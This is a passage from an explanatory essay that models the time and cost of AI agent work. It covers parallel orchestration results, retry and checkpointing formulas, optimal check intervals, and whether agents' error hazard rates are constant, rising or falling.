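Several groups in 2026 treated the work of AI agents as a network of this kind and timed it. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) note in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* that every step adds to the cost of a run, but only the critical path determines its duration. They trained an orchestrator, a program that decides which agent steps to run for each question and in what order. During training, they penalized every step for slowness, with the largest penalties for steps on the critical path. A second small model ended the run early if further steps seemed unlikely to help.

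They tested the system with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on four sets of questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The system took 56% to 76% less time than MaAS, a similar orchestrator trained without regard to time, with similar or slightly better accuracy. On school mathematics, the time per question fell from 48 seconds to 12.

Focusing on the critical path explains only part of the gap to MaAS. When Shi and colleagues removed the time penalty, the system still needed just 16 seconds for a school mathematics question, so most of the gap has some other cause. Applying the same penalty to all steps, not just those on the critical path, made runs 9% to 12% slower. Asking the model once to reason step by step took 7 seconds, with an accuracy of 89% instead of 94%.

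*Optimize Once, Execute Fast (2026)* describes a method for editing an existing workflow. Some edits delete an agent, and others remove an arrow so that two agents can work at the same time. Neither kind of edit can make the run longer for any fixed set of durations, so neither can raise the average finishing time, even with merge bias, as long as agents work equally fast without the outputs they used to wait for. On seven sets of questions, these edits shortened workflows in which agents worked one after another in random order by 7 to 9 seconds, and average accuracy did not fall.

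The same experiments included a discussion format in which all the agents worked in parallel for three rounds, each ending in a merge point. Discussions took 14 to 21 seconds per question, compared with 6 to 12 seconds for workflows built with the new method.

These questions take seconds, so the results may not apply to jobs that take hours. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026) uses longer tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require web searches, files and code. It compares three ways of dividing the work: step by step, in parallel where the work separates naturally ("balanced"), and in parallel with much smaller pieces ("aggressive"). It also varies the number of complete attempts at each task. The following results are for tasks of medium difficulty.

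| Division of the work | Accuracy, one attempt | Time, one attempt | Accuracy, five attempts | Time, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 29% | 164 s | 33% | 207 s |
| Balanced | 29% | 154 s | 37% | 188 s |
| Aggressive | 28% | 144 s | 25% | 174 s |

Splitting the work into the smallest parts was fastest, but it used the most text and, with five attempts, gave the least accurate answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to redundant work and difficulty recombining the parts.

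The time saved was also much smaller than one would expect from the network. On these tasks, the balanced division shortened the longest chain of dependent steps by 42%, from 5.7 steps to 3.3, but with three attempts per task it cut the running time by only 7%. The step count leaves out waiting at merge points, the extra work of coordination, and large differences in how long steps take. The balanced division did far better on GAIA2-mini, a newer set of tasks run with a different model, where it cut the time for one attempt from 681 seconds to 244. With five attempts there, the aggressive division was slower than the balanced one.

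### When is it worth working in parallel?

Subtasks with no arrow between them may still depend on each other. In the shop's network, the basket and the payments module can be changed at the same time. But if one agent stores prices in pounds and the other expects pence, the two modules won't work together, even though each is fine by itself. A single agent working on both would probably have chosen one unit and kept to it.

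Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, argue that plans written by language models tend to miss such hidden dependencies, which include naming, formats and design decisions. Parallel work then brings two extra costs. Each agent spends time rediscovering things that the planner already knew, and someone has to reconcile the results afterwards. A group of subtasks with durations $d_i$ should therefore run in parallel only if

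$$\sum_i d_i > \max_i d_i + C_{\text{explore}} + C_{\text{align}},$$

where the two $C$ terms are the extra costs in time. The shop's six modules take 6 hours in sequence and, with exponential durations, 2.45 hours in parallel. Working in parallel is quicker on average as long as the two costs add up to less than about three and a half hours.

SquidAgent, the system that Lin and colleagues built around this rule, is also designed to reduce the overhead of parallel work. Each parallel agent starts with a copy of the planner's conversation, and the planner writes down shared conventions before the agents begin. On nine programming and writing tasks that each produced between 6 and 27 files, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when both used the same model. Its work met 98% of the items on a checklist, compared with 97% for Claude Code. Two of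 the other parallel systems in the comparison, Flow and MacNet, produced fewer words per second than Claude Code.

An important part of the gain came from choosing when not to work in parallel. On four of the tasks, running every eligible group of subtasks in parallel lowered the output per second by 32%. One of these tasks was a mathematics reference with six chapters and four appendices that referred to each other. Writing the chapters in parallel was worthwhile, but writing the appendices in parallel reduced the system's output from 45 to 51 words per second to 34 to 41.

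The rule has to be applied before the work starts, so the system needs forecasts. Lin and colleagues asked the model to predict how long each of 59 subtasks would take, and its predictions were almost unrelated to the actual times (rank correlation 0.16). The model tended to give the time a human engineer would need. It was much better at predicting how much text it would write (correlation 0.77), so SquidAgent uses predicted text length instead of predicted time. This works for subtasks that are mostly writing, but it misses time spent waiting for tests, searches or other tools.

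Using forecasts also reintroduces merge bias, because the rule compares the sum of the predicted lengths with the largest of them, and the largest prediction is usually less than the average time the longest subtask actually takes. To allow for errors, SquidAgent works in parallel only when the predicted time in sequence is at least 1.9 times the predicted time in parallel. For the shop, the predicted times are 6 hours in sequence and 2 hours in parallel (including an hour for writing conventions), a ratio of 3. With exponential durations, the parallel work takes 3.45 hours on average, so the real ratio is about 1.7, which is below the threshold. In the 14 groups of subtasks that Lin and colleagues examined, predicted and actual ratios were generally close, so the bias was probably small. It would be larger for work such as debugging, where the length of a subtask is much harder to predict.

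## What does a failed subtask cost in time, and how often should work be checked?

So far, mistakes in the shop's job have added no time, because nobody noticed them. Once someone notices a mistake, the agent has to redo the work, which delays the finish.

Suppose a perfect, instant check follows each subtask, and the agent repeats the subtask until it passes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of attempts is $1/p$, or $1/0.9 = 1.11$ for the shop's subtasks. With exponentially distributed durations, the average finishing time grows by the same factor, from 8.45 hours to 9.4, and the job always comes out right. If the only check is at the end and any mistake means starting over, the job takes 3.5 attempts on average, or about 30 hours.

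Rework creates merge bias even when every attempt takes the same time. If each attempt took one hour, six parallel subtasks would finish together without rework. With rework, each subtask would take 1.11 hours on average, but the slowest of the six would average 1.53 hours.

### The cost of starting again

For a job of length $T$ with a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, an attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the job needs $e^{\lambda T}$ attempts on average. If errors go undetected until a check at the end, every attempt runs for the full length, and the total work averages $Te^{\lambda T}$. A job eight half-lives long then needs $2^8 = 256$ attempts on average, or 2,048 half-lives of work. With a check after every half-life, each of the eight pieces needs two attempts on average, and the total is 16 half-lives.

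When a failure is obvious at once, as when a program crashes, the agent doesn't waste time finishing a doomed attempt. An attempt then lasts $(1-e^{-\lambda T})/\lambda$ on average, and multiplying by the number of attempts gives

$$\frac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{\lambda}.$$

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) derives a more general formula that includes the time to save work, recover, and detect the error. Without those added times, the average work for the eight-half-life job, in half-lives, is as follows.

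| When errors come to light | Return to the start of the job | Return to the start of the current half-life |
|---|---|---|
| At the next check | 2,048 | 16 |
| At once | 368 | 11.5 |

Noticing errors at once helps a good deal, but going back a shorter way helps far more.

Silent errors are probably the more important case for agents. In a blog post titled *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, software developer Gorman (2026) argues that people who report long unattended coding runs often have broken code and don't know it.

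The formula for silent errors assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), failed runs took 4.07 times as long as successful runs and cost 1.27 times as much. At a 50% success rate, there is on average one failure for every success, so each success would take about five times as long as a successful run alone, instead of twice as long.

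The formula also assumes that every job of a given length is equally difficult. Suppose half of these jobs succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The easy jobs need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need 10, so the overall average is 5.6 attempts, rather than the two implied by the average success rate of 50%. If the agent can't do some jobs at all, retrying them won't help.

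### When the average time becomes infinite

Variation in job length can have a similar effect. Sheahan and several co-authors studied jobs that have to start over after every failure, like a download that loses everything when the connection drops. They assumed a constant failure rate and job lengths with an exponential tail, so very long jobs are rare. The total times still follow a power law, so extreme delays are much more common than very long jobs. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007), Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues extended the result to many other distributions and proved that total times have a heavy tail whenever job lengths have no upper limit.

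To see where the power law comes from, let $m$ be the average job length and $M$ the average time between failures. The chance that a job is longer than $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$, and finishing a job of that length takes about $Me^{t/M}$. For the total to exceed some large time $x$, the job must therefore be longer than about $M\ln(x/M)$, which has probability

$$e^{-(M/m)\ln(x/M)} = \left(\frac{x}{M}\right)^{-M/m}.$$

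Longer jobs are exponentially rarer, but the time needed to finish them also grows exponentially with their length. If failures come every ten hours on average and jobs average five hours of work, the share of jobs that take longer than a given time falls roughly with the square of that time, so about a quarter as many jobs take more than 2,000 hours as take more than 1,000.

*Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) states that when job lengths and times between failures are exponentially distributed, the mean total time, including restarts, is infinite if the average job length $m$ is at least the average time between failures $M$. If $m < M$ and failures are detected immediately, the mean is $mM/(M-m)$. With failures every ten hours on average, the mean is 10 hours for jobs that average five hours, 90 hours for jobs that average nine, and infinite for jobs that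 average ten. If errors go undetected until the end of each attempt, the first two figures rise to 20 and 900 hours.

Real jobs have a maximum length, so the average time to finish one is finite, but it depends largely on that maximum. Suppose jobs average ten hours in length, failures come every ten hours, and the agent's owner rejects jobs longer than 50 hours. The average time to finish a job is 40 hours. If the owner accepts jobs of up to 100 hours, the average rises to 90 hours, even though fewer than 1% of jobs are longer than 50 hours.

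The power law doesn't apply to a single job of known length. Such a job can take very long on average, but the chance of an extreme delay falls exponentially with its length. The power law also requires every attempt at a job to involve the same amount of work. If each attempt drew a new length at random, the average time to a success would be $m$ regardless of the failure rate, because the agent would eventually draw a short one. An agent that restarts may find a shorter route, but it still has to do the work that every route requires.

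Saving work periodically may not remove the infinite average either. Sodre finds the same threshold when the gaps between saved states are random and have no upper limit. An agent that saves only at convenient stopping points could have this problem, but setting a maximum gap would prevent it.

### How far apart should checks be?

Frequent checks reduce rework but take time themselves. Suppose a check costs $c$, finds every mistake, and comes after every $x$ hours of work. If it finds a mistake, the agent goes back to the last point that passed. Each stretch costs $x+c$ per attempt and needs $e^{\lambda x}$ attempts on average. A job of length $L$ has $L/x$ stretches, so its total cost is

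$$L\left(1+\frac{c}{x}\right)e^{\lambda x}.$$

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives $x(x+c) = c/\lambda$, so the best interval is

$$x = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2+4c/\lambda}-c\right) \approx \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

The approximation works when a check costs much less than the work an agent typically does between failures.

Operators of supercomputers use a similar rule to decide how often to save a running program. Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006 put the best interval between saves at about $\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$, where $c$ is the time a save takes. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, explains the extra factor of 2. A crash comes halfway between saves on average, so it wastes half the interval's work, while a silent error always wastes all of it because the program keeps running until the next check.

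Take an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, a job of 40 hours, and a check that costs half an hour. To keep the units simple, let the agent work at the speed of a human expert, so that an hour of task length takes it an hour. The exact formula gives an interval of 2.45 hours. Rounding this to 2.5 gives 16 stretches, and the total is

$$16 \times (2.5+0.5) \times 2^{0.25} = 57 \text{ hours}.$$

With one check at the end, the total is $40.5 \times 16 = 648$ hours. The table gives the total for other intervals, and for a check equivalent to five hours of the agent's work.

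| Hours of work between checks | Total, check costs 0.5 hours | Total, check costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 61 | 218 |
| 2.5 | 57 | 143 |
| 5 | 62 | 113 |
| 10 | 84 | 120 |
| 20 | 164 | 200 |
| 40 | 648 | 720 |

The interval between checks doesn't need to be exact. With the quick check, halving or doubling the best interval adds less than 10% to the total time. This is useful because nobody knows an agent's exact half-life on a new kind of work.

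*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for work divided into steps and tests it on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers, in which each result feeds into the next. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong and, without checks, completed 51 of 100 chains correctly, against a forecast of 45%. A program then acted as a perfect checker, and each check was assumed to take as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. With one-step checks, checking every four steps required the least work, an average of 24.2 steps per chain against a forecast of 24.4. With the two larger checks, the best intervals were 8 and 16 steps. All three intervals matched the forecasts, although for the largest check the formula puts the total work at intervals of 8 and 16 within 1% of each other.

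Zhao and colleagues also found that errors were much more common at some points in the chains than at others. The forecasts were accurate even though they assumed a constant error rate. However, the chains were short and involved one kind of calculation, and a program could check with certainty whether each stretch was right.

### Cheap agents and expensive reviewers

In these formulas, $c$ is the cost of a check relative to the cost of the agent's work. If a person does the checking, $c$ rises as agents get cheaper. Suppose a reviewer costs £60 an hour and spends half an hour on each check. If the agent also costs £60 an hour, a check costs as much as half an hour of its work, and the whole job costs about £3,425. If the agent's price falls to £6 an hour, a check costs as much as five hours of its work, and the best interval between checks rises to about 6.4 hours.

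In practice this means six stretches of 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the job costs about £667. The agent's price has fallen by 90%, but the cost of the job by only 81%, and reviewing now makes up 43% of that cost, up from 17%. It is cheaper to have the agent redo more faulty work than to pay the reviewer to check more often.

The cheapest schedule is no longer the fastest. A check still takes half an hour of real time, so the job takes about 68 hours with six stretches and 57 with sixteen. With the cheaper agent, keeping the shorter interval would save 11 hours but cost about £190 more.

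A faster agent has the same effect on time. If the agent works ten times as fast as a person, a half-hour check takes as long as the agent needs to do five hours of a person's work. The job then takes about 11 hours instead of 57, which is only about five times as fast. All this assumes a reviewer is free whenever the agent needs one.

### Saving work and checking it

A saved state lets an agent resume after a failure, but the saved work may still be wrong. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), published on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes durable execution, a common way to save an agent's progress. The system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. If the program crashes, it runs again from the beginning, but uses the recorded results to rebuild its state instead of repeating those steps.

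Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for delivery. If the program crashes during those three weeks, durable execution lets it carry on without asking for approval again or placing a second order. But durable execution doesn't ensure that the work is correct. If the agent ordered the wrong part, the record contains the wrong order, and the restarted program will wait for that part to arrive. The supplier might also have changed the price in the meantime.

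Supercomputers have the same problem when faulty hardware silently changes data, because a program may save the damaged data before anyone notices. Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk for a machine that has an error about every nine hours, detects it after about 17 minutes on average, and keeps only the last three saved states. If saving takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance of having no good copy left at some point during ten days of work is about 1 in 2,600. If saving takes only one minute, the best interval falls to less than 35 minutes and the risk rises to one in two. The three copies then cover a much shorter period, so by the time the machine detects an error, all three may contain it.

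Aupy and colleagues solve this by checking the work right before some of the saves, so that the program always has a copy known to be good. When checks take longer than saves, it can make sense to save several times between checks. Checks usually do take longer for agents, since storing another version of some files is almost instant.

Frequent saves are valuable even if nobody checks the work until the end, provided someone can then find the last good version. Suppose the final check finds a mistake, and the agent goes back to just before the first error and redoes everything after it. An error at time $t$ costs $L-t$ hours of rework, and errors arise at rate $\lambda$ along the job, so the average total is

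$$L + \int_0^L \lambda(L-t)\,dt = L + \frac{\lambda L^2}{2}.$$

The 40-hour job then takes about 95 hours, compared with 640 if the agent starts over each time, not counting checks. The total now grows with the square of the job's length instead of exponentially. To find the last good version, Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tests the middle version and then repeats in whichever half contains the first error. With 80 saved versions, this takes about seven extra checks per error and adds roughly ten hours in total.

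An agent's saved state usually includes its conversation so far, which affects what it does next. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that state is worth keeping after a failure. They caused a temporary failure while Qwen3 30B, an open model, worked on each of 30 tasks that it normally completed reliably. The agent then restarted the task, resumed with an error message in its conversation, or rolled back to the beginning of the current request. These were the results when a tool failed late in the task.

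| Recovery | Correct runs | Energy per run (joules) | Energy per correct run (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 | 1,833 |
| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 | 1,510 |
| Roll back | 27 of 30 | 1,295 | 1,439 |

Resuming used the least energy per run but produced the fewest correct results, so rolling back used less energy per success. With only 30 tasks, chance could account for much of the difference in success rates. Across the types of failure tested, restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming when the failure came early, but resuming used 24% less than restarting when it came late.

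Let $S$ be the energy spent before the failure and $E$ the energy of a complete run. Restarting takes $S+E$ in total. Resuming takes $E+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is any extra energy caused by continuing from the interrupted state. If the chances of success are $p_R$ after restarting and $p_K$ after resuming, restarting is cheaper per success when

$$\frac{S+E}{p_R} < \frac{E+\Delta}{p_K}.$$

Given the success rates in the table, and assuming that resuming takes no extra energy, restarting would use less energy than resuming only if the agent failed before using a sixth of the energy of a full run. The failures in this experiment were immediately obvious and left the earlier work intact. Silent errors would make resuming less attractive, because the saved work might contain them.

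### Does the cost of a success grow exponentially?

A common argument holds that agents will remain uneconomic for long jobs because the cost of a success grows exponentially with the job's length, while a person's pay grows only in proportion to it. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator based on Ord's half-life model, multiplies the cost of one attempt by $2^{T/h}$, the average number of attempts needed when the job has length $T$ and the agent has half-life $h$. The default settings are a half-life of 5 hours, 80 agent steps per hour of human work at 22 cents each, and a person who costs 150 dollars an hour.

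With a constant hazard rate, the agent is cheaper than the person under these settings for jobs of up to about 15.5 hours. A 40-hour job costs $704 per attempt and needs 256 attempts, so a success costs about $180,000, compared with $6,000 for the person. A model that cost a tenth as much per step would raise the limit only to about 32 hours.

The formula assumes that nobody finds a mistake until the end and that the agent then starts over. With regular checks, the average total cost grows only in proportion to the job's length. Suppose the same person checks each stretch of four hours' worth of work, and each check takes half an hour and costs 75 dollars. An attempt at one stretch costs about 145 dollars including the check, and each stretch needs 1.74 attempts on average. The ten stretches together cost about 2,500 dollars, less than half of what the person would charge for the whole job.

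The calculator also has a setting for the time a person spends reviewing each attempt, which is zero by default. Reviewing each of the 256 full attempts for half an hour would cost 19,200 dollars, more than three times what the person charges to do the job. The calculator can also use a hazard rate that falls during the task. With the default shape parameter of 0.7, the 40-hour job would need about 20 attempts instead of 256, but agents' hazard rates may not actually fall.

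Regular checks keep the time a job takes proportional to its length only if they catch every mistake. Zhao and colleagues also give a formula for the share of accepted work that is wrong when checks are imperfect. If the earlier agent with a half-life of 10 hours is checked every 2.5 hours, and each check misses one mistake in ten, about 1.9% of accepted stretches are wrong. If later checks don't catch these mistakes either, the 40-hour job succeeds 74% of the time. The success rate still falls exponentially with length, but the half-life rises from 10 hours to about 92.

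A half-hour check of four hours' work may also be unrealistic. If the reviewer has to read everything the agent has produced, a check takes longer when there is more work to review. When reviewing time is exactly proportional to the amount of work, spacing checks further apart saves no reviewing time, and Zhao and colleagues show that checking after every step is best. The total time still grows in proportion to the task's length, but reviewing may take so long that the agent is no longer worth using.

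Some work also can't be checked usefully until much later. A flaw in the shop's database design might go unnoticed until the joint test, after the agent has built six modules on top of it. Suppose 20 hours of the 40-hour job have to run without a useful check, while the rest has a half-hour check every 2.5 hours. With a half-life of 10 hours, the job takes about 111 hours, 82 of them on the unchecked stretch. If that stretch is 30 hours long, the job takes about 258 hours.

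## Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

The half-life model assumes that an agent is as likely to go wrong in the last hour of a task as in the first. Some researchers have tested this by comparing success rates on short and long tasks, and others by counting how often an agent makes errors early and late within single runs. The two methods can give opposite results, so a finding from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

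Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour jobs and 60% of eight-hour jobs. A constant hazard rate would predict only 43% for the eight-hour jobs. The agent may make fewer mistakes as it works through a job, or the long jobs may be easier per hour, or they may include many that this agent never gets wrong. We can't tell which from the two success rates alone.

### Success on tasks of different lengths

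Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}.$$

The hazard rate at length $t$ is $k\lambda(\lambda t)^{k-1}$. It is constant when the shape parameter $k$ is 1, which gives the half-life model. It falls with length if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. With $k=0.6$, the hazard rate at eight hours is 44% of the rate at one hour.

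Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model and for the human experts. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for the experts. Hamilton took this to mean that people become much less likely to fail once they are past the start of a task, while the error rate of AI models falls less. More capable models had a smaller $\lambda$, which lowers the hazard rate at every task length, but their $k$ was no different from that of less capable models.

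This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in February 2026, because $k$ came out significantly below 1 for every model. A closer fit alone would not have been decisive, since an extra adjustable number always improves a fit. Ord put the typical $k$ at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for the strongest models.

The value of $k$ matters most for high success rates. Solving the Weibull formula for the length at which success falls to $s$ gives

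$$T_s = \frac{(-\ln s)^{1/k}}{\lambda}.$$

Dividing the 99% horizon by the 50% horizon cancels $\lambda$ and gives $(0.01005/0.6931)^{1/k}$. This ratio is 1/69 when $k=1$, but about 1/1,160 when $k=0.6$. The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last row uses METR's logistic curve with the $\beta$ of 0.86 from earlier.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 100-hour task |
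|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, $k=1$ | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 8 min 42 s | 0.1% |
| Weibull, $k=0.9$ | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 14 min | 5 min 26 s | 0.4% |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s | 6% |
| Weibull, $k=0.37$ | 28 min | 3 min 41 s | 0.4 s | 20% |
| Logistic, $\beta=0.86$ | 2 h | 47 min | 2 min 52 s | 12% |

For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower $k$ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The formula can't be trusted too far, because it gives a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds, which implies that a human-like worker would fail one time in a hundred at tasks shorter than any real task.

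The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a joint analysis slightly favored the logistic. The curves almost coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the data lie, but diverge outside that range. Ord gives a 99% horizon that is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under the logistic, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

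METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for much the same reason. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a mistake in their set-up, no agent can reach a 99% success rate.

Fitting choices also affect the slope. In March 2026 METR described an unintended penalty in its method that had made all its curves a little too shallow and generally shortened the 80% horizons. The $\beta$ of 0.86 predates that correction, so it is probably slightly low. Estimates for individual models are also noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected a low, human-like $k$. Its fitted $k$ was about the same as other models', and Ord could not explain why.

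### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The hazard rate measured across tasks can fall even if it doesn't fall within any one task. Suppose an agent's hazard rate is constant within each task, but half of its tasks are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Constant rate, matched at one hour |
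|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 57% | 0% | 29% | 0.7% |

The agent works in the same way throughout, although the column for all tasks, taken alone, makes it look as if the agent gets safer with time. It fails 27% of one-hour tasks, but lengthening tasks from eight hours to nine removes less than 4% of its remaining successes. This is because by eight hours it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and 16-hour figures has a $k$ of about 0.5, close to what Ord reports for real agents.

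Real tasks do differ in this way, as GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon showed. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. Instead, it solved about a third of them in every run and another third in none.

The pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs all had the same result for 83% of all combinations of AI model and task. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, this would be true of about 60% of them.

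They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so an agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours. Between two and 30 minutes, an agent's success rate barely changes with task length. This looks like a very low hazard rate per minute of human work, even if the agent is as likely as ever to get any particular action wrong.

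Differences in difficulty also make a horizon harder to interpret. In the two-group example, the 80% horizon is about six and a half hours for the easy tasks, 19 minutes for the hard ones, and 41 minutes for the mixture. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. The 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty differed by about a factor of ten from the 80% horizon for the average over all tasks.

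The average curve over all tasks is the right one for predicting success on a new task when only its length is known, whatever gives the curve its shape. But deciding whether the tenth hour of a run needs closer supervision than the first requires knowing whether the failure rate changes during the run.

### What two runs of the same task can show

Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* works out how much the curve of success against length can reveal. Zhao gives each task its own difficulty $Z$, so that the chance of completing it is

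$$p = e^{-Zt^k}.$$

Here $k$ describes how the hazard rate changes within each task, and the spread of $Z$ describes how tasks differ. Averaging $p$ over the tasks of each length gives the curve that METR plots. Zhao shows that a logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any $k$ at or above $\beta$, given a suitable spread of difficulty. With a $\beta$ of 0.86, the same curve could come from hazard rates that fall slightly ($k=0.9$), stay constant ($k=1$), or rise steeply ($k=2$) within tasks. A Weibull fit has the same limitation, so Hamilton's values are lower limits for the $k$ of individual tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a $k$ of 0.53 instead of 1.

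Repeating a task provides the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent, they both succeed with probability

$$p^2 = e^{-2Zt^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)^k},$$

which is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This is easiest to see with a constant hazard rate. Two one-hour runs and one two-hour run then contain the same amount of risk, so they are equally likely to be free of failures. If the hazard rate rises within a task, the two-hour run is riskier, because it includes a dangerous second hour. If the hazard rate falls, the two-hour run is safer.

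METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough version of this test. If the model succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, two runs both succeed on about $1/3 + 1/3 \times 1/4$, or 42%, of tasks near its horizon. With a $\beta$ of 0.86, one run on tasks twice as long succeeds about 35% of the time. Two short runs both succeed more often than one long run does, which suggests a rising hazard rate.

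Zhao ran the full test on METR's two public collections of runs. In the older collection, the estimated $k$ ranged from about 2.3 to 4.1 for the five strongest models (OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5), and the 95% intervals ruled out a constant hazard rate for all five. By these estimates, two GPT-5 runs would both succeed on one-hour tasks about as often as a single run would succeed on 74-minute tasks. In the newer collection, the intervals for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising rate. Zhao found no clearly falling rate for any model in the main analyses.

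This conclusion is tentative. Runs launched together may fail together because of a shared technical fault, which would look like a rising hazard rate. Zhao therefore repeated the test with pairs of runs from different batches. All five models in the older collection still showed a rising rate, but only three of the five that could be tested in the newer collection did. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models in the newer collection showed a clear rise.

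The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data include each task at only one length, so we can't use them to check this. Repeated runs of the same task agree so often that the estimates would also fit a simpler explanation, in which a model either can or can't do each task and harder tasks tend to take people longer. We could then infer little from a high $k$ about whether a model is more likely to fail in its eighth hour than in its first.

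### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Experiments that score every step avoid some of these problems. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model was given the plan and all the information, so it only had to repeat the same simple operation.

With step-by-step reasoning turned off, all but the smallest of the open Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

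To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained only correct answers, any decline had to come from the length of the conversation. The smaller models did decline, but much larger ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to perfect. With wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell further in all of these models, including the larger ones. They call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in the most likely way. More errors are a likely continuation of a text full of errors.

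Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, behaved differently. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 was as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Its written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

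Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models a wrong attempt at a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. Average accuracy on four sets of hard competition mathematics problems fell from 51% to 18% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 86% to 83% for GPT-5, and from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3 Pro. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not restore the open models' accuracy on most tests. In a number puzzle where the structure of solutions can be compared, the new solutions resembled the wrong attempt more closely than solutions written from scratch did.

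The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A model that keeps a running total can ignore how it made its earlier additions, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the wrong text is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve. An agent that has tried and failed to fix a bug is in the same situation as the model in that experiment.

The number of mistakes matters too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after models saw one earlier mistake, and by between 24% and 62% after five. The mistakes were wrong answers picked at random from multiple-choice options, so models were misled even by errors they would have been unlikely to make themselves. The models also became more confident after seeing a wrong answer.

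Self-conditioning makes later steps less accurate, but that doesn't mean the hazard rate rises. The hazard rate counts only the first mistake, and self-conditioning starts after it. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step until it makes one, and after that it gets only 40% of steps right. Over 30 steps, its average accuracy falls from 84% in the first ten to 56% in the last ten, even though the hazard rate stays at 5%.

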